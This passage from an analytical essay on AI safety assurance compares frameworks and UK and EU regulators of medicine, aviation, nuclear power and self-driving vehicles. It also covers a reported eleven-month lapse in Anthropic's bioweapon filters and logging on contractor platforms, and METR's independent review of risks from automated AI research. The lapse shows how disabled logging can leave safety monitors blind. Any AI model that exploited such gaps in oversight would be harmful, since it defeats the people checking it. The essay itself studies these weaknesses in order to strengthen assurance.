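Some of these failures were gaps in the analysis that a better framework could have closed. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that its filters against helping people make biological weapons had been off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 contractors and 133 million conversations had passed through these platforms, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). A setting intended only for Anthropic's staff had turned off both the filters and the record-keeping, so the monitoring systems had no records to examine. The company later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

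The February report had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. An STPA control diagram showing everyone with access to the models should have included the contractors, and STPA's standard prompts would have led the analysts to ask what happens if the filter fails to act and nobody receives a warning. Bloomfield and Rushby would describe this as drawing the system boundary too narrowly.

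A framework could also have dealt with the open hazards on the Nimrod by forbidding anyone to sign the safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard was still unclassified. Software could enforce such a rule and catch the missing survey answer.

No template can stop a contractor from marking a hazard as closed when it isn't, or make a customer care whether it is. Those failures depend on who does the assessment and what they stand to lose. QinetiQ was officially independent and still did not ask the right questions. An independent reviewer also needs expertise, access to the evidence and freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

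METR has some of these, but partly at Anthropic's discretion. In November it published a more thorough assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Using extensive non-public data, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

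That right matters because a company that can veto critical reviews can leave the public with a favourable selection, even if every published review is honest. Reporting only the best of five trials distorts the evidence in the same way. There is no sign that Anthropic has suppressed a review, but readers should not have to trust that it won't.

The reviewers' own interests are harder to regulate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that someone who co-wrote METR's November research received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at them. Cotra, for example, is married to a member of OpenAI's board.

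Cotra's remedy is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the quality of an investigation. This would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Publication would also help with selective evidence, though the evidence most relevant to risk may also be what a company most wants to keep from its competitors. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's November research on these grounds.

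Publication alone also doesn't stop anyone from using a dangerous system. METR can publicly disagree with Anthropic but cannot prevent it from using a model. The Ministry of Defence had the authority to reject the Nimrod safety case but didn't examine it closely enough to see why it should. Preventing both kinds of failure would require a reviewer who can refuse approval and has no stake in granting it.

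## How regulators of dangerous industries use both

Unlike METR, regulators of medicine, aviation, nuclear power and road vehicles can refuse approval. Most also work from an official list of principles, so their practice shows how much such a list helps in making binding decisions.

### Five principles without a law

In March 2023 the UK government set out five principles for AI in every sector. It asked existing regulators to apply them instead of creating an AI regulator, and promised to avoid heavy-handed legislation, according to the UK government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) summarises the principles in MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024):

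- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems work safely throughout their life, and people keep identifying and managing the risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** AI systems are appropriately transparent and explainable. (The summary adds nothing to the name.)
- **Fairness:** they do not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** someone oversees their supply and use, with clear lines of responsibility.
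- **Contestability and redress:** where appropriate, people can challenge a harmful decision or outcome.

In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked 14 public bodies, including those for medicines, nuclear power and workplace safety, to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. It wanted each to describe the risks in its field, the steps it was taking and whether it had the necessary skills. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) explains that the government gave the principles no legal force so that it could adapt them more easily.

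Officials' power to approve or refuse anything therefore comes from existing laws on medical devices, aircraft and so on, not from the principles. The principles also leave open how strict regulators should be. The Conservative and Labour governments kept the same basic arrangement, but according to *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey by the law firm Bird & Bird, the Conservative government expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while the Labour government encourages them to promote innovation.

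### What the medicines regulator built underneath

An AI scan reader is almost certainly a medical device, so its maker must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA found that these regulations already matched the five principles well and announced some additions.

| Principle | What already existed | What MHRA planned in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Duties to reduce risks and monitor devices after sale | Stricter classes for many AI products; guidance on cyber security |
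| Transparency and explainability | Rules on labelling, usability and stating the device's purpose | Guidance on how people use AI devices |
| Fairness | International guidance on bias, which MHRA encourages makers to use | A continued commitment to equitable access |
| Accountability and governance | Quality management systems and defined responsibilities | Plans that set out in advance how a model may change |
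| Contestability and redress | Incident reports from manufacturers and the public | Stronger reporting duties |

The match is loosest in the last row. A patient can report a misread scan to MHRA, but a report is not compensation.

Device law also increases scrutiny with risk, from Class I to Class III. Its weakness is in Class I, because manufacturers can sell those devices without an independent assessment, and many AI products were in that class. MHRA planned to move many of them to higher classes. This approach depends on judging risk correctly, and the manufacturer often made that judgement.

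Bird & Bird report that by early 2026 the government had made no binding changes to these regulations to deal with AI. It had strengthened the general duty to monitor devices after sale, a change that *UK Looks To Modernize Medicines And Medical Device Regulation* (Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou, 2026) dates to June 2025.

MHRA had meanwhile set up a National Commission to design a new framework. In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, its chair, Alastair Denniston, described some starting principles, beginning with "safe", as "more like compass points rather than a map". A call for evidence then drew 761 responses. Most health professionals, healthcare providers and companies wanted "significant reform" but not a "complete overhaul", while patients and the public split almost evenly between the two, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call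 for Evidence* (2026).

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the existing framework was enough to ensure safety and performance. Yet in *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the trade body techUK states that two-thirds of industry respondents said the framework restricted innovation. People chose whether to respond, so these figures do not measure general opinion. The two complaints are compatible because regulators can demand a lot before a product goes on sale and still learn too little about it afterwards.

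The commission reported in September 2026 with 44 recommendations. Several would change how a hospital gets a new scan reader:

- **Staged authorisation.** MHRA would first allow the product under close supervision, much as a learner drives with L-plates, and give it fuller approval once it had performed well in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes this and the plan for continuous monitoring.
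- **Change control plans.** The maker would declare in advance which changes it might make to the model, and within what limits.
- **Contracts.** The maker and the hospital would write down who is responsible for each control on risk, so that frontline staff do not carry it all.
- **Redress.** Health bodies would work together to ensure that patients can obtain it when their care falls below a reasonable standard. This deals with the gap in the table above.

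Seven manufacturers took part in the second phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's scheme for testing regulatory problems on real products. Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou report that the amount of human oversight a device needs can change during its life, so assessors need to check it more than once. They also report that manufacturers struggled to set performance thresholds that both matter to patients and can be detected by monitoring.

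Suppose the scan reader found 90% of fractures before approval, and doctors would want to know if this fell to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need this many confirmed fractures:

[(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 315

A hospital with 30 fractures a month would need more than ten months. Pooling its results with other hospitals might be better, but someone has to work that out beforehand, and "robustness" does not prompt anyone to do so.

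On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The law has not changed yet, so a scan reader still gets its approval under regulations from 2002, three and a half years after the five principles appeared. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) forecasts draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026, and both a detailed timetable and a consultation on classifying devices by spring 2027.

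### Aviation regulators wait for evidence

The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), also centres its approach on the five principles. But it uses them to develop policy, and its paper on them calls regulations and standards "paramount" for assuring modern AI. In its strategy, the CAA (2024) commits to keeping existing rules that work well and updating those that do not. It plans systemic reviews and mandates for new rules in 2026–28. Meanwhile, its staff explain how current rules apply to AI.

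The strategy distinguishes between "frozen" models, which stop learning before they go into service, and online-learning models, which keep changing as they operate. The principles do not make this distinction, and an airline could describe either kind as "robust". The CAA thinks it reasonable for aviation to concentrate on frozen models, because engineers are much more likely to be able to show that a system is safe if they can predict its behaviour.

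The Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry of Defence set up after the Nimrod review, is more open about what it does not know. Its notice to the defence industry, *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), warns that AI may create risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It also states that the regulator cannot yet prescribe how to resolve these problems without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the aircraft to limit what the AI can do wrong.

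Schuett and colleagues recommend principles in this situation, with more rules as practices mature. The military regulator cannot say exactly what evidence about a neural network would be good enough, so in addition to principles it relies on the structure it already has (a safety case for the whole aircraft) and on the design around the network.

### Nuclear power: a list for the inspector, an argument from the operator

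In nuclear regulation, the regulator works from principles and the operator supplies a structured argument, called a safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes Safety Assessment Principles, mainly for its own inspectors. Under its site licence, the operator must demonstrate that its operations are safe and identify the limits they must stay within. Inspectors use the principles to decide what to examine and whether the operator's argument is good enough.

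Operators can propose a solution that departs from individual principles if they can show that it reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which is what the law requires. An inspector who treated the principles as a checklist would be misusing them.

The principles are also much more detailed than the government's five. They cover leadership, the choice of site, engineering, fault analysis and waste, and ONR's technical guides expand on them. Some include numbers, such as those for the risk that an accident at the site kills a person outside it. That risk should be no higher than 1 in 10,000 a year, and the objective is 1 in a million. Between these figures, inspectors expect the operator to justify not reducing the risk further. Below the objective, the legal duty still applies, but inspectors do not normally need to press for more.

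For safety systems that depend heavily on software, inspectors look for two kinds of evidence, neither of which can simply replace the other. *Production excellence* means that the developers followed good practice at every stage, from specification to testing. *Independent confidence-building* means that people outside the development team have examined the finished product thoroughly.

Production excellence is difficult to show for a neural network, because nobody writes the detailed specification that engineers would normally check the code against. An operator who wanted to use one in a safety system would probably need much stronger independent tests, or a simple backup like the hard-wired system at Sizewell B. The principles do not specify which is enough for a particular reactor, but they give the inspector good reasons to ask the operator, who has to answer.

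ONR keeps this arrangement in its work on AI. It has explored uses of AI with developers in a regulatory sandbox, and in 2024 it published joint advice with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. In it, the regulators consider an AI system's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. A program that suggests when to repaint a fence needs a very different safety case from one that can shut down a reactor, even if both use the same kind of model.

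This division of labour could have helped the Nimrod's reviewers, because a list of principles does not depend on what the argument's author chose to include.

### What a careful and competent driver would do

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds a list of principles into the approval process for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. A vehicle can be authorised only if it can drive itself safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and whoever assesses this must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Transport Secretary must prepare that statement and lay it before Parliament.

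Parliament requires ministers to write the principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose a self-driving car never speeds, and so avoids many fatal crashes, but sometimes hits cyclists whom an attentive driver would have seen. It could have fewer crashes than the average driver and still fall short. Courts also have long experience of applying this standard to particular incidents, because a person commits careless driving by falling below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

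It is harder to apply the standard to a vehicle that has not yet driven much. Britain has about 1,600 road deaths a year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or roughly one per 200 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than this, a company would need about three times that distance without a death:

3 × 200 million = 600 million miles

The figure covers only the average, which can hide a group that the car handles badly, as it did with SMIRK and road workers. The company would also have to start again, at least in part, after any major change to its software. It therefore needs other evidence, such as simulations, track tests, trials of rare situations and records of less serious incidents, and an argument that connects this evidence to the claim about safety.

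In summer 2025 the government called for evidence on the safety principles, including how to interpret the standard and measure performance against it. From December 2025 to March 2026 it sought views on the wider scheme, including authorisation and the monitoring of vehicles in use. A list of principles does not settle these questions, which the Act leaves to regulations and guidance.

The Act does make a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it lets regulators suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Ministers must also monitor how the vehicles perform in general and report every year on whether this is consistent with the principles. With these powers behind it, a short list of principles can affect decisions in a way that ALTAI cannot, because using ALTAI is voluntary.

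### From seven requirements to European duties

The European Union turned principles into law more directly. The AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, and most of these duties correspond to one of the expert group's seven requirements.

| Expert group's requirement | Duty for high-risk systems in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Let people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it; make them aware that they may rely on it too much |
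| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks throughout the system's life; achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cyber security |
| Privacy and data governance | Use suitable, well-managed data (privacy is mainly a matter for data protection law) |
| Transparency | Supply instructions, technical documents and automatic logs |
| Fairness | Examine the data for harmful bias and take steps to correct it |
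| Society and environment | No general equivalent; voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Run a quality management system and complete an assessment before sale |

ALTAI's question about a stop button has become a legal requirement for a stop button or similar procedure, where appropriate. The law leaves out most of ALTAI's requirement on society and the environment, much as the ALTAI assessment of SMIRK did. When people turn a broad list into something an inspector can enforce, they tend to lose the parts that no single manufacturer controls.

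The duties apply to two groups of AI systems. The first is systems with listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, and systems that classify emergency calls. A new version of the Copenhagen system would probably qualify. The second is AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products.

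One reason for the delay is that the law leaves most of the technical detail to European standards bodies, which have fallen behind schedule in writing it. The law requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, without giving a figure. A company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Experts on standards committees, many of whom work for the industry, will therefore decide much of what the seven requirements mean in practice.

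For most of the listed uses, companies will also carry out the assessment themselves, which is one of ALTAI's weaknesses. But a false answer will be riskier than under ALTAI, because authorities can demand the documents and impose fines.

Most of the EU's AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but EU aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and took comments until February 2026.

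The proposal grew out of several years of concept papers, in which EASA adapted ALTAI's questions for aviation and made them one part of a larger scheme. The scheme also includes a safety assessment, requirements on how people work with the system, and "learning assurance", which is a way to gain confidence in a model by controlling how it is developed. Engineers specify and check the data, train and verify the model, then convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft and verify that too. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay, gives the length of the agency's concept paper as 239 pages.

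EASA also adjusts its requirements to how much the AI does. At the lowest level the AI assists a person, at the next it works with a person as a team, and at the highest it acts with little or no human supervision. The November 2025 proposal covers only the first two levels. The agency has not yet proposed requirements for the most autonomous systems, where the stakes may be highest, so more risk does not immediately bring more structure and may mean that nobody can get approval yet.

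### Attempts to simplify

Structured frameworks are expensive for regulators as well as companies. In April 2024 the MHRA had about three full-time-equivalent staff working on AI devices, and expected to have seven or eight within a year. Governments also want quicker approvals. The British government intends to cut the administrative cost of regulation by a quarter, or £5.6 billion a year, by the end of the current Parliament, according to its *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). It plans one law that would let regulators relax rules temporarily so that companies can test products in real markets, and another to modernise nuclear regulation.

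The simplifications so far take several forms. The MHRA has proposed to accept devices with European approval indefinitely, and to give faster access to those approved in Australia, Canada or the United States. This saves British reviewers work only because another regulator has already done it. The Department for Transport is giving the CAA wider powers to exempt companies from some safety requirements, for instance when they test new types of aircraft. The health commission recommends lighter oversight where evidence shows the risk is low.

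None of these regulators has gone back to approving dangerous products with a list alone. The Ministry of Defence's revised standard of 2005 and the Overarching Properties come closest, but both still require the supplier to argue its case.

The greater danger is probably that a product escapes the framework because someone has classed it as harmless. HTN reports that the MHRA does not regulate AI tools as medical devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review. This spares many useful products a long approval. But a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy could kill a patient if a busy doctor does not notice. The MHRA leaves hospitals to consider what safe use of these tools requires.
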